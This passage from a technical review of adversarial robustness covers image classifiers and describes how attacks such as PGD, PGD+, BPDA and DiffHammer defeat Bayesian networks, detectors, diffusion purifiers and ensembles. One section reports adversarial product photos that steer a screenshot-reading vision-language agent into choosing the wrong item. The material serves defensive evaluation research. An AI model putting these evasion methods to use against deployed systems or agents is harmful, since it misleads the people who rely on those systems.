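The cats-and-dogs detector had different problems. Its network used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output by the mean and spread over a batch of images. These values should be fixed at test time, but the code kept recomputing them. Because it processed clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches, the detector could tell the groups apart by their batch statistics. The code also clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although their scale ran to 255. This wiped out most of each picture and left the noisy images looking much alike, so the network's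 uncertainty about them was very low. The detector accepted them and rejected the clean and adversarial images, which made the published detection curves far too optimistic.

After Feng and colleagues corrected these faults, the detector did no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over total uncertainty. They then attacked the network with dropout switched off and used the result as the starting point for an attack on the full model's uncertainty. This reduced accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

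In the fourth paper, Jiaru Zhang and colleagues added a training penalty meant to make Bayesian networks more robust. Their attack followed the gradient of one randomly drawn network, with a step size thousands of times larger than ε, so every step jumped to the edge of the perturbation set. The corrected attack lowered accuracy on digits from 11.38% to 4.22% at ε = 0.16, and from 3.64% to 0.04% at ε = 0.3.

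The table shows what happened to the networks of Carbone and colleagues.

| Inference method | Attack | Reported accuracy | Accuracy when re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

These drops overstate the effect of the errors. Carbone and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and 15 steps of PGD, while the re-test took 40 steps and seems to have used ε = 0.3. Part of the drop from 97.0% to 2.19% therefore comes from allowing changes three times as large.

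A later version of the paper, by Bortolussi and colleagues, who include the original team, reports new PGD results at ε = 0.1 for a network with one hidden layer. These are 86.4% for HMC, 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for ordinary training. The HMC figure is over ten points below the original 97.0%, though for a different network. The attack still averages gradients, so even these figures are probably too high. The earlier version concluded that Bayesian networks "can evade a broad class of adversarial attacks", while the later one concludes more modestly that they can provide additional robustness.

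Bortolussi and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no gradients from the model, because it estimates them by changing the input slightly and observing the output. It too succeeded less often on Bayesian networks than on ordinary ones. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the attack can stall, just as PGD can, when the output hardly changes near the image.

Feng and colleagues varied the perturbation size ε from almost nothing to the standard limits and saw no clear advantage for Bayesian networks in that range. At small ε, however, robust accuracy depended heavily on the random seed and the training settings, so comparing two individual networks gives little evidence about which type is more robust.

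### Accuracy under a corrected attack

For their own tests, Feng and colleagues trained new networks with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, ordinary variational inference and function-space variational inference. The last method fits a distribution over the functions a network can compute instead of over its weights, and it gave some of the best uncertainty estimates available at the time. The attacker knew the full model and took 40 PGD steps, each of which raised the loss on the average prediction of ten networks drawn from the posterior. The table shows the results for a small convolutional network on FashionMNIST with ε = 0.1, and for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

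| Method | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 92.33% | 6.73% | – | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.04% | 5.37% | 94.12% | 26.45% | 4.23% |
| Variational inference | 92.58% | 5.50% | 94.75% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational inference | 92.58% | 5.45% | 93.48% | 43.85% | 5.18% |
| Ordinary training | 92.27% | 8.02% | 93.46% | 23.95% | 4.74% |

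Under PGD, every network's accuracy falls below the 10% expected from random guessing, and the Bayesian networks do no better than the ordinary one. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, the same small network's accuracy was between 0.5% and 1.1% with every method. Feng and colleagues did not try to reduce accuracy to zero, but think a more carefully tuned attack could.

The FGSM column shows how easily a weak test can mislead. On CIFAR-10, function-space variational inference leads ordinary training by 20 points under FGSM but by less than half a point under PGD.

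### Selective accuracy

A Bayesian network that mislabels attacked images could still be useful if it were unsure about them. Feng and colleagues measured this with average selective accuracy:

1. Mix equal numbers of clean and attacked images.
2. Rank them by the total uncertainty of the network's prediction.
3. Reject the most uncertain share, and compute accuracy on the rest.
4. Repeat for every rejection rate from 0% to 99%, and average the results.

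Suppose the network labels all 50 clean images correctly and all 50 attacked ones wrongly. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, so accuracy on the remaining images rises from 50% to 100% once half are gone. The worst possible detector rejects the clean images first, so accuracy falls to 0%. Feng and colleagues give a perfect detector a score of 87.5, a random one 50 and the worst 12.5.

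The two extremes are slightly off because they assume that accuracy changes linearly as images are rejected. After a perfect detector has rejected 25 attacked images, 50 of the remaining 75 are correct, which gives an accuracy of 66.7%, not 75%. The exact maximum is 84.7 (½ + ½ ln 2, as a percentage) and the exact minimum is 15.3, so a score of 15 is already as bad as possible.

Feng and colleagues designed a two-stage attack, PGD+, that targets both the label and the uncertainty. The first 40 steps push the prediction away from the label the network originally gave, so the attacker doesn't need to know the true one. The next 40 steps start from the resulting image and lower the network's uncertainty, while staying within ε of the original image. PGD+ worked better than aiming all 80 steps at the label alone or at a weighted sum of both goals.

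| Method | Digits, PGD | Digits, PGD+ | FashionMNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.16 | 60.16 | 47.73 | 41.30 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.58 | 27.33 | 31.92 | 28.89 | 22.85 | 19.73 |
| Variational inference | 35.28 | 20.28 | 30.68 | 24.92 | 19.78 | 19.89 |
| Function-space variational inference | 38.79 | 17.52 | 30.94 | 24.17 | 20.82 | 20.09 |

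All methods except HMC scored far below a random detector, which means they were more certain about the attacked images than the clean ones. Plain PGD was enough to cause this, although it does not target uncertainty. This is probably because PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which drives the network towards high confidence in a wrong class.

HMC did better, scoring 60.16 on digits, somewhat above a random detector, but only 41.30 on FashionMNIST. This suggests that a more accurate posterior improves detection, even though it did not improve the predicted labels. How much exact inference would improve detection is unknown. The HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues trained it on 10,000 images and kept 100 samples from the posterior. Its clean accuracy on digits is also unclear, since the paper gives about 96% in one place and 99.26% in another.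 The digits score of 60.16 was measured under one particular attack, and a stronger attack could lower it.

### Steering the uncertainty

An attacker can do damage without changing any predicted label. In 2021 Galil and El-Yaniv altered images so that a model became less certain when it was right and more certain when it was wrong. Accuracy stayed the same, but the attack would have misled anyone who used the model's confidence to decide when to trust it. The attack needs the true labels, which a real attacker may not have.

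Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, generalised the idea. Their attacker chooses a target value G for some average that the model reports, such as its predicted price for a house, and looks for the allowed input x′ that brings the average μ(x′) closest to it:

$$\min_{x'} \big(\mu(x') - G\big)^2, \qquad \text{with gradient } 2\big(\mu(x') - G\big)\,\nabla\mu(x')$$

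Both factors of the gradient are averages over the posterior. Estimating them from the same sample of networks would correlate their random errors and bias the product, so the attacker draws a separate sample for each.

A second version of the attack minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the whole predictive distribution and one that the attacker has chosen. The attacker could choose a distribution that puts nearly all the probability on a wrong class, or one that spreads it evenly over all classes so that the system rejects a legitimate input. The attack uses samples from the posterior and works however the defender obtained them, whether by HMC or variational inference.

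### Adding adversarial training

Even if Bayesian averaging offers no protection by itself, it might still add something to adversarial training. Liu and colleagues tried combining the two in 2018 with Adv-BNN, which trains a variational Bayesian network on adversarial examples made against it. Zimmermann showed a year later that Adv-BNN was considerably less robust when the attacker averaged gradients over several draws of the weights. This attack is stronger than following the gradient of one random network at a time, but weaker than attacking the average prediction. Feng and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Bayesian part contributed to the robustness that remained. In 2022 Doan and colleagues observed that this kind of training can make the sampled networks nearly identical, which removes the benefit of averaging, and proposed a training objective to prevent this.

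Such methods may also not be Bayesian. Variational inference approximates the posterior for a fixed set of training data. If the data change with the weights, as adversarial examples do, the result no longer approximates that posterior, and there is less reason to trust its uncertainty estimates.

Ye and Zhu's Bayesian adversarial learning (2018) has a related flaw. It uses Gibbs sampling, alternating between drawing attacked data given the current weights and drawing weights given the current attacked data. This produces samples from a posterior only if both steps use conditional distributions of the same joint distribution. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) prove that no such joint distribution exists for this method. It therefore does not sample from a posterior, though it may still make networks more robust.

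They propose a model in which the attack itself is random. An image x turns into an attacked image x′ with probability p(x′ | x, θ), and the network has to predict the label from x′:

$$p(y \mid x, \theta) = \int p(y \mid x', \theta)\, p(x' \mid x, \theta)\, dx'$$

Using this formula in Bayes' rule gives a posterior that favours weights which do well on attacked images. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case with a single set of weights and an attack that always produces the worst image. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) applies a similar approach to a much simpler model, whose worst-case loss has an exact formula, and derives bounds on the model's error on new data.

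Arce and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits with 50 steps of PGD and a limit of 2 on the Euclidean length of the change.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 6% |
| One-step adversarial training | 87% | 14% |
| One-step attack with random noise, half the images clean | 96% | 67% |
| Mixture of several random attacks | 97% | 70% |
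| Attacks generated by a second network, half the images clean | 96% | 60% |

The seemingly large gains show that training on random attacks works better than training on a fixed one-step attack. They do not measure the value of Bayesian averaging, because every network compared, including the undefended one, is a variational Bayesian network. One-step training is also a weak baseline, and the comparison omits the many-step training that Mądry and colleagues made standard.

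A proper test would add Bayesian averaging to a strong adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, then attack the average prediction of both the original and the Bayesian version. None of these papers reports such a test, and RobustBench doesn't provide one because it excludes models that make random choices. The nearest comparison is between TRADES and the random-weight method of Jin and colleagues, which scores about one point higher.

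### Proofs for Bayesian networks

Proofs are harder to obtain for a Bayesian network than for a single one, because its answer depends on a whole distribution of weights. In 2019 Cardelli and colleagues settled for a statistical guarantee. They drew networks from the posterior, checked each for an allowed change that would alter its answer, and used the share of vulnerable networks as an estimate. By a standard bound, estimating a share to within η with a failure probability of at most γ takes

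$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2\eta^2}$$

networks. For an error of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 networks for every test image.

Such an estimate describes a single network drawn at random, whereas the system's prediction is the average over all networks. If 80% of the posterior provably gives "cat" a probability of at least 90% on every allowed alteration, the average is at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, even if the other networks give it zero, so no allowed alteration can change the label. The average can also be stable when an attacker could fool each network separately with a different change.

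In 2021 Wicker and colleagues built worst-case bounds of this kind into training, so that the posterior favours provably robust networks. Feng and colleagues object that this again departs from Bayesian inference. They also found both familiar errors, the double softmax and the averaged gradients, in the code used to attack the trained networks. With that code, the measured accuracy of an HMC network on FashionMNIST was 40% at ε = 0.1, but Feng and colleagues expect about 6% under a correct attack. The faulty attack does not invalidate the proved lower bounds on robustness, but it makes it impossible to judge how far the true robustness exceeds them.

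A narrower prior also limits how fast a network's output can change. Blaas and Roberts found in 2021 that priors which keep the weights small make Bayesian networks more robust but stop them from fitting the data, while wide priors do the opposite. Ordinary networks face much the same trade-off.

### The condition that fails

Gal and Smith's theorem assumes that a network's answer is invariant to changes that preserve an image's label, and that the network is uncertain away from its training data. Practical networks fail the first condition, because an adversarial change preserves the label but alters the answer. The second condition should still make them uncertain about adversarial images, but PGD+ finds images close to the original that they confidently misclassify, so they fail that condition too.

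In another experiment, Feng and colleagues mixed ordinary test images with unrelated ones, such as clothing for a network trained on digits, and measured selective accuracy again. Without an attack, the Bayesian networks trained on digits scored about 84, almost the maximum. The researchers then altered only the unrelated images, by no more than the usual ε, to lower the network's uncertainty about them. The score of function-space variational inference fell from 84.10 to 15.45. On CIFAR-10, where the unrelated images were house numbers, all three methods fell from between 77 and 81 to about 15.3, the worst score possible. HMC fell to 47.16 on digits and 45.14 on FashionMNIST, slightly worse than random rejection. Uncertainty does rise on most unfamiliar images, but the theorem requires it to rise on all of them, and an attacker needs to find only one exception near each image.

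## Detecting, cleaning and ensembling inputs

PGD+ defeats Bayesian detectors because an attacker can lower a network's uncertainty just as easily as change the label it predicts. The same problem affects other defences that don't change how the classifier is trained, including other kinds of detector, purification and ensembles.

### Detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some were extra networks trained to tell altered images from ordinary ones, and others looked for statistical oddities in the pixels or in the classifier's hidden layers. Several worked well against an attacker who didn't know about them. Two of the trained detectors, for example, caught at least 98% of altered handwritten digits.

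A detector is just one more function of the image, so an attacker can include it in the target. Suppose the classifier gives each of N classes a score $Z_i$, and the detector outputs a number D that is positive for "adversarial". Carlini and Wagner merged the two into a single classifier with an extra class for rejection:

$$G_i = Z_i \ \text{ for } i \le N, \qquad G_{N+1} = (D+1)\,\max_j Z_j$$

If the classifier's highest score is 9, for "dog", and the detector's output D is 0.5, the rejection class scores 13.5 and the combined model G rejects the input. If D is −0.5, the rejection class scores 4.5 and G answers "dog". An ordinary attack on G that aims for "dog" therefore has to fool the classifier and the detector together. On digits the attack succeeded every time, and the average Euclidean length of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10 the average length rose by less than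 5%.

Some detectors relied on quirks of the data. One broke images into a sum of standard patterns and found that altered digits made unusual use of the rarest ones. This happened because the attacks had changed the border pixels, which are almost always black in these digit images. An attacker can leave the border alone, and the difference did not exist on CIFAR-10. Another detector measured how closely an image's hidden-layer features resembled those of the training images. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images looked more typical than the originals by this measure.

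Against a fully informed attacker, five of the ten detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. The dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues was the hardest to beat. On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, though people still could not see them. Attackers didn't need the detector's weights. When Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of one defended digit classifier on different data and attacked the copy, 98% of the resulting images also fooled the original.

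### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if computing time doesn't matter, a defence that can reject images altered by up to a given amount can be turned into one that correctly labels images altered by up to half that amount.

A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every change up to ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. Anyone who has such a detector can turn it into a classifier that never rejects:

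1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all the images within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

This classifier is robust at distance ε/2. If an attack changes an image x into x̂, at most ε/2 away, the search in step 2 always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and so within ε of x. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts in that range, so the classifier's answer is correct. The same argument in coding theory shows that a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

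The reduction also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. Suppose this detector accepted an attacked image at distance ε from the original image x and gave it a wrong label. The image halfway between the two is within ε/2 of the attacked image, so it would have the same wrong label. But it is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so the detector cannot make this error.

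Tramèr used the reduction to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Miller and colleagues, for example, claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes with a Euclidean length of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, when the best known classifier had 30%. Lee and colleagues claimed 81% for their 2018 detector at 20/255, while the best classifier reached 59% at 10/255. None of the teams claimed a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested their detector only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke many of these defences.

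The reduction doesn't prove such claims false. Step 2 searches an enormous set of images for every rejected input, so the constructed classifier may be too slow to use even if the detector is as good as its designers say. Tramèr is sceptical of the claims because robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing time. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. This argument rests on experience, and a method that turns extra computation into robustness would undermine it. The proof also requires a true measure of distance, so it doesn't cover stickers and other patches, whose size is usually given as an area.

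### Blurring and compression

The simplest cleaning methods use ordinary image processing. Carlini and Wagner tested a defence that blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it. The blur undid 80% of the weaker changes made by an attacker who didn't know about it. But blurring is equivalent to adding one more layer to the network, and when they attacked the blur and the classifier together, they needed no larger changes than without the blur.

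JPEG compression is harder to differentiate. It describes each 8 × 8 block of an image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. Suppose the step is 20 and a pattern has strength 47, which JPEG rounds to 40. If an attacker raises the strength by 2, to 49, the result is still 40 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it by 4, to 51, the result is 60, so compression makes the change five times as large. JPEG therefore removes perturbations chosen without regard to the rounding, but can amplify those chosen to exploit it.

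Attackers get around the rounding with BPDA. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works for blurring and JPEG because their output stays close to the input. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which JPEG reduced the success rate of an attack on a vision-language model from 93.3% to 21.6%. The rate rose back to 53.3% once the attacker optimised through the compression.

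### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model can remove much more from an image and then fill in plausible detail. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which works as follows:

1. Mix the attacked image $x_a$ with random noise n: $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,n$. The factor α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises.
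2. Run the denoiser, a network that has learned from clean images to estimate the noise in a picture. Remove a little of the estimated noise, add a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeat until none is left.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

A full diffusion process turns a picture into pure noise in 1,000 steps, and DiffPure typically uses the first 100. At that point α is about 0.9, and the noise shifts a typical colour value by about 40 on the 0–255 scale. This is five times the attacker's usual limit of 8, so it should drown out the perturbation. DiffPure also needs no adversarial examples for training and can protect an existing classifier.

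The choice of noise level is a trade-off. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as noise increases, but noise also destroys what the picture shows. They proved that, with high probability, the distance between the purified image x̂ and the original x satisfies

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \le \lVert \delta \rVert + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma} - 1}\;C_1 + \gamma\,C_2$$

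where δ is the attacker's change, γ grows with the noise level, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on it. This bound is lowest when there is no noise at all, and then it equals the size of the attacker's change. It describes the damage that noise can do, but it gives no guarantee that purification removes anything.

In experiments with DiffPure, clean accuracy fell steadily as the number of noise steps rose, while robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 peaked at 75 steps and then fell. With 100 steps, DiffPure had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured on 512 test images. The best adversarially trained network of the same design trained without extra data had 65.24% robust accuracy.

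### Re-tests with better gradients

*DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles that defeat standard attacks on diffusion purification: vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. Computing a gradient directly uses too much memory because it requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation and needs only a fixed amount of memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make it misleading.

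Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, built their attack on a short version of the defence that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, often five. They computed the gradient of this version directly, then tested the resulting images on the full defence. The table shows how much DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 depends on the attack.

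| Attack | How it obtains the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | ignores the purifier | 81.45% |
| PGD, averaged over randomness | adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, Nie and colleagues | adjoint method | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack | directly, short version | 63.60% |
| PGD, averaged over randomness | directly, short version | 46.84% |

The last figure is almost 24 points below the original. In a separate re-test, *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83% using the full gradient and many averaged runs. BPDA does badly here because it treats the purifier as if it left images unchanged. A diffusion purifier substantially changes even clean images, so the attack moves in the wrong direction. AutoAttack probably does worse than PGD because it adjusts its steps according to the loss, which here varies randomly between runs.

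A weak attack can also lead designers to make a defence worse. GDMP, a similar purifier, steers the denoiser towards the input image to preserve its content. Steering seemed to make no difference under BPDA, where robust accuracy was 75.59% with it and 75.23% without it. With direct gradients, accuracy was 24.06% with steering and 38.44% without, and a version that steers by structural similarity reached only 6.88%. This makes sense, because steering towards the attacked image also means steering towards the perturbation.

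Lee and Kim used their findings to design a purifier that runs for eight rounds and starts with little noise. Its accuracy under attack was 55.82%, nine points higher than DiffPure's. Adversarially trained classifiers of the same design kept 65% to 66% accuracy under PGD and 61% to 63% under AutoAttack.

### How much of the robustness is randomness

DiffPure's own experiments gave an early sign that randomness matters. With a denoiser that adds no fresh noise along the way, robust accuracy was 39.86% instead of 70.64%, although clean accuracy was slightly higher. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who knew their random choices, and concluded that these defences mainly use randomness to evade the attack and cannot remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise found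 that purifiers smooth or redirect a perturbation more often than they restore the clean image.

Randomness is less useful against an attacker who can try more than once. If a purifier lets an adversarial image through 10% of the time, it has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of stopping ten attempts in a row. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that testing DiffPure with a single attempt at 8/255 overstates its robustness to ten attempts by 17.9 points. Randomness also makes DiffPure inconsistent on unaltered images. Its average accuracy on them was 90.98%, but it classified only 76.56% correctly on every attempt.

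Averaging the gradient over many runs, the usual remedy for randomness, has a weakness that Wang and colleagues call a gradient dilemma. Suppose that making a pixel brighter fools half of the possible purifications and making it darker fools the other half. The average gradient is zero, so the attack makes no progress, although either change would succeed half the time. DiffHammer avoids this by repeatedly estimating which purifications share a weakness, then following mainly their gradients. At 4/255, half the usual limit, it reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 66.62%, against 69.80% for PGD with plain averaging. Only 35.16% of images were classified correctly on every attempt.

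In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) blame the same two faults, inaccurate gradients and tests that try a single purification, and conclude that diffusion purification collapses once both are corrected. They also argue that the attack makes the diffusion model itself produce adversarial images instead of clean ones. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak's strongest attack, which spreads smooth changes over the image, left two standard purifiers with 0.0% on CIFAR-10. That attack limits how different the image looks instead of how much each colour value changes, so the 0.0% is not comparable with the 46.84% at 8/255.

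### Purifiers in front of AI agents

Lin and colleagues tested these methods on AI agents that read screenshots. Their agent, built on the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, sees a web shop page with five products and has to choose the one it was asked for. The attacker controls the photo of one wrong product and tries to make the agent pick that product. The changes to the photo can be as large as 64/255, eight times the usual limit, so they are visible, but the products remain recognisable.

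One attacker knows the agent's model but not the defence, while the other knows both and optimises the image through the defence. The table gives the share of 60 pages on which the agent still chose correctly, and how much each defence lowers accuracy on unaltered pages.

| Defence | Cost on clean pages (points) | Attacker unaware of defence | Attacker aware of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
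| Random noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer diffusion | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Divide-and-Conquer is a 2025 purifier that adds more noise where the model's attention is strongest. JPEG and plain noise lose most of their protection against an informed attacker. Diffusion keeps far more of its protection, although two of its three versions lose 30 points or more.

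These diffusion figures are upper bounds, and probably loose ones, because the attack ran for only 60 steps. When Lin and colleagues extended part of the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a restart, accuracy with the fixed-level purifier dropped from 95% to 80%. Divide-and-Conquer lost only 2.5 points in the same check. They did not run this check on the version with more noise, so its 80.8% is the least certain number in the table. With only 60 pages, the margins of error are also about ten points or more either way.

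The study clearly shows the noise trade-off, at least for attackers who don't know the defence. Noise levels are given as fractions of the full diffusion process.

| Noise level | Cost on clean pages (points) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

Above a level of 0.3, the noise removes more of the product than of the attack. Attempts to choose the level more cleverly did not help. A purifier that estimates the right amount of noise for each image did 18 points worse than a fixed level that lowered performance on clean images by the same amount, because it hardly reacted to smooth perturbations. Diffusion models also work at a fixed resolution. Shrinking photographs to fit lowered scores on questions about text in the picture by 35.7 points, while purifying the full-size image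 in overlapping tiles lowered them by 4.0.

### Ensembling several readings of one image

Another idea is to make an attacker fool many readings of the same image at once. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave a single network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. They also attached classifiers to many of the network's intermediate layers, on the theory that an attack that fools the final layer may not fool the earlier ones.

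They combined these classifiers with a rule called CrossMax. It first subtracts each classifier's highest score from all of that classifier's scores. For each class, it then subtracts the highest resulting score that any classifier gives and takes the median. Suppose two classifiers score an image 5 and 6 for "cat" and 4 and 5 for "dog", while a third, whose scores the attacker controls, gives "cat" 0 and "dog" 20. The plain average favours "dog" by 9.7 to 3.7. Under CrossMax, "cat" wins by 0 to −1, because one classifier's extreme score can no longer outweigh the other two.

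Without adversarial training, the method reached an accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 of about 72% on CIFAR-10, close to the record, and 48% on CIFAR-100, above the previous record. Attacks on the model also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, which seemed to confirm that its robustness was real.

Later in 2024, Jie Zhang, Carlini, Tramèr and others re-tested the defence and traced its apparent robustness to gradient masking, caused by the randomness and the voting rule. They first reported that standard adaptive techniques cut accuracy under attack from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. Fort replied in early 2025 that their code had let some changes grow far beyond the 8/255 limit, and that the defence kept some robustness when the limit was enforced. He was right about the error. The corrected attack is weaker, but it still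 reduces accuracy to less than 15% on both data sets, so the main conclusion stands.

### Adding these methods to adversarial training

A defence that is weak alone could still be worth adding to an adversarially trained classifier. Nie and colleagues reported that purification improved such classifiers, but they measured the improvement with the adjoint method. Lee and Kim repeated the test with direct gradients on two networks, one trained with TRADES and a stronger one from Gowal and colleagues (2021).

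| Classifier | No purification | 100 noise steps | 200 noise steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

Purification made both networks less robust, especially the better one. This is probably because the purified image can differ from the original by more than 8/255, which takes it outside the range the network has learned to handle. Wang and colleagues also warn that purification can weaken robust models.

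The evidence for ensembling is no better. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 78% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they added adversarial training to their method, which would beat every model on the leaderboard. But that figure comes from AutoAttack, which had overstated the robustness of the version without adversarial training by about 50 percentage points.

Only the option to reject inputs has a gain in robustness that follows from a proof. When Tramèr wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outside data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. His reduction turns it into a detector with 79% at 8/255, where comparable classifiers that always answer had about 65%. The detector needs a slow search for every image, and its clean accuracy also falls to 79% because it rejects unaltered images on which the classifier isn't robust. Certified defences in practice also show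 nearly the same robust accuracy when a detector faces perturbations twice as large. One certified classifier has a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separate certified detector, which runs efficiently, has 37% at 8/255.

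## Defences with a proof

Certified accuracy cannot fall when somebody finds a better attack, because it counts only images for which a proof covers the whole perturbation set. Exact methods, such as the solver of Tjeng and colleagues, determine for each image whether an adversarial example exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that nobody had scaled such methods beyond networks of about 100,000 units. Larger networks need conservative methods, which compute a guaranteed limit on how far the output can move. These methods certify an image only if the correct class keeps its lead in the worst case within that limit, so they may leave out images that are robust.

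### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) sends a box of possible values through the network instead of a single image. Each input value starts as an interval from x − ε to x + ε. For a layer that computes Wx + b, a box with midpoints m and half-widths r turns into a box with

$$m' = Wm + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| is W without its minus signs. A ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, does so at both ends of its interval.

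Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The inputs pass through two layers of two neurons to produce a score s, and a positive score means "cat". The neurons' values all stay positive, so the ReLUs change nothing.

| Layer | Value | True range | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a = x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
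| First | b = x₁ − x₂ + 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Second | c = a + b | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Second | d = a − b + 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Score | s = c − d − 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.4 |

The first layer's bounds are exact for each neuron separately. But the box also contains the pair a = 1.2 and b = 1.2, which no input can produce, because a = 1.2 requires x₂ = 0.6 and b = 1.2 requires x₂ = 0.4. IBP doesn't account for the neurons' shared inputs, so its intervals are 0.4 too wide in the second layer and 0.8 too wide for the score. The true score never drops below 0.2, so no attack can succeed, but IBP can't prove this because its interval extends to −0.2.

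Tighter methods track formulas as well as numbers. In this example they give s = 0.6 + 2(x₁ − x₂), which is never below 0.2. When a ReLU could be either on or off, the formulas become inequalities and lose some precision. Modern verifiers then split the problem into one case with the unit on and one with it off, and bound each case separately. With enough time this gives an exact answer, but the number of cases can double with every unit.

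### Training a network that a verifier can handle

Verifiers fail to prove robustness for networks trained with ordinary adversarial training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network against PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The network had 73.55% accuracy on clean images and 41.99% under AutoAttack, but a leading verifier could not prove any of the first ten images robust within a limit of 1,000 seconds.

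Certified training computes the loss from the lowest score that the final box allows for the correct class and the highest scores it allows for the others. The result is an upper limit on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD gives a lower limit. Training then favours weights that keep the box small, which restricts what the network can learn. At 2/255, a network trained with IBP had 67.49% clean accuracy, compared with 88.67% for the adversarially trained network of Melis and colleagues.

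The leading methods therefore mix the two kinds of loss:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adversarial}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

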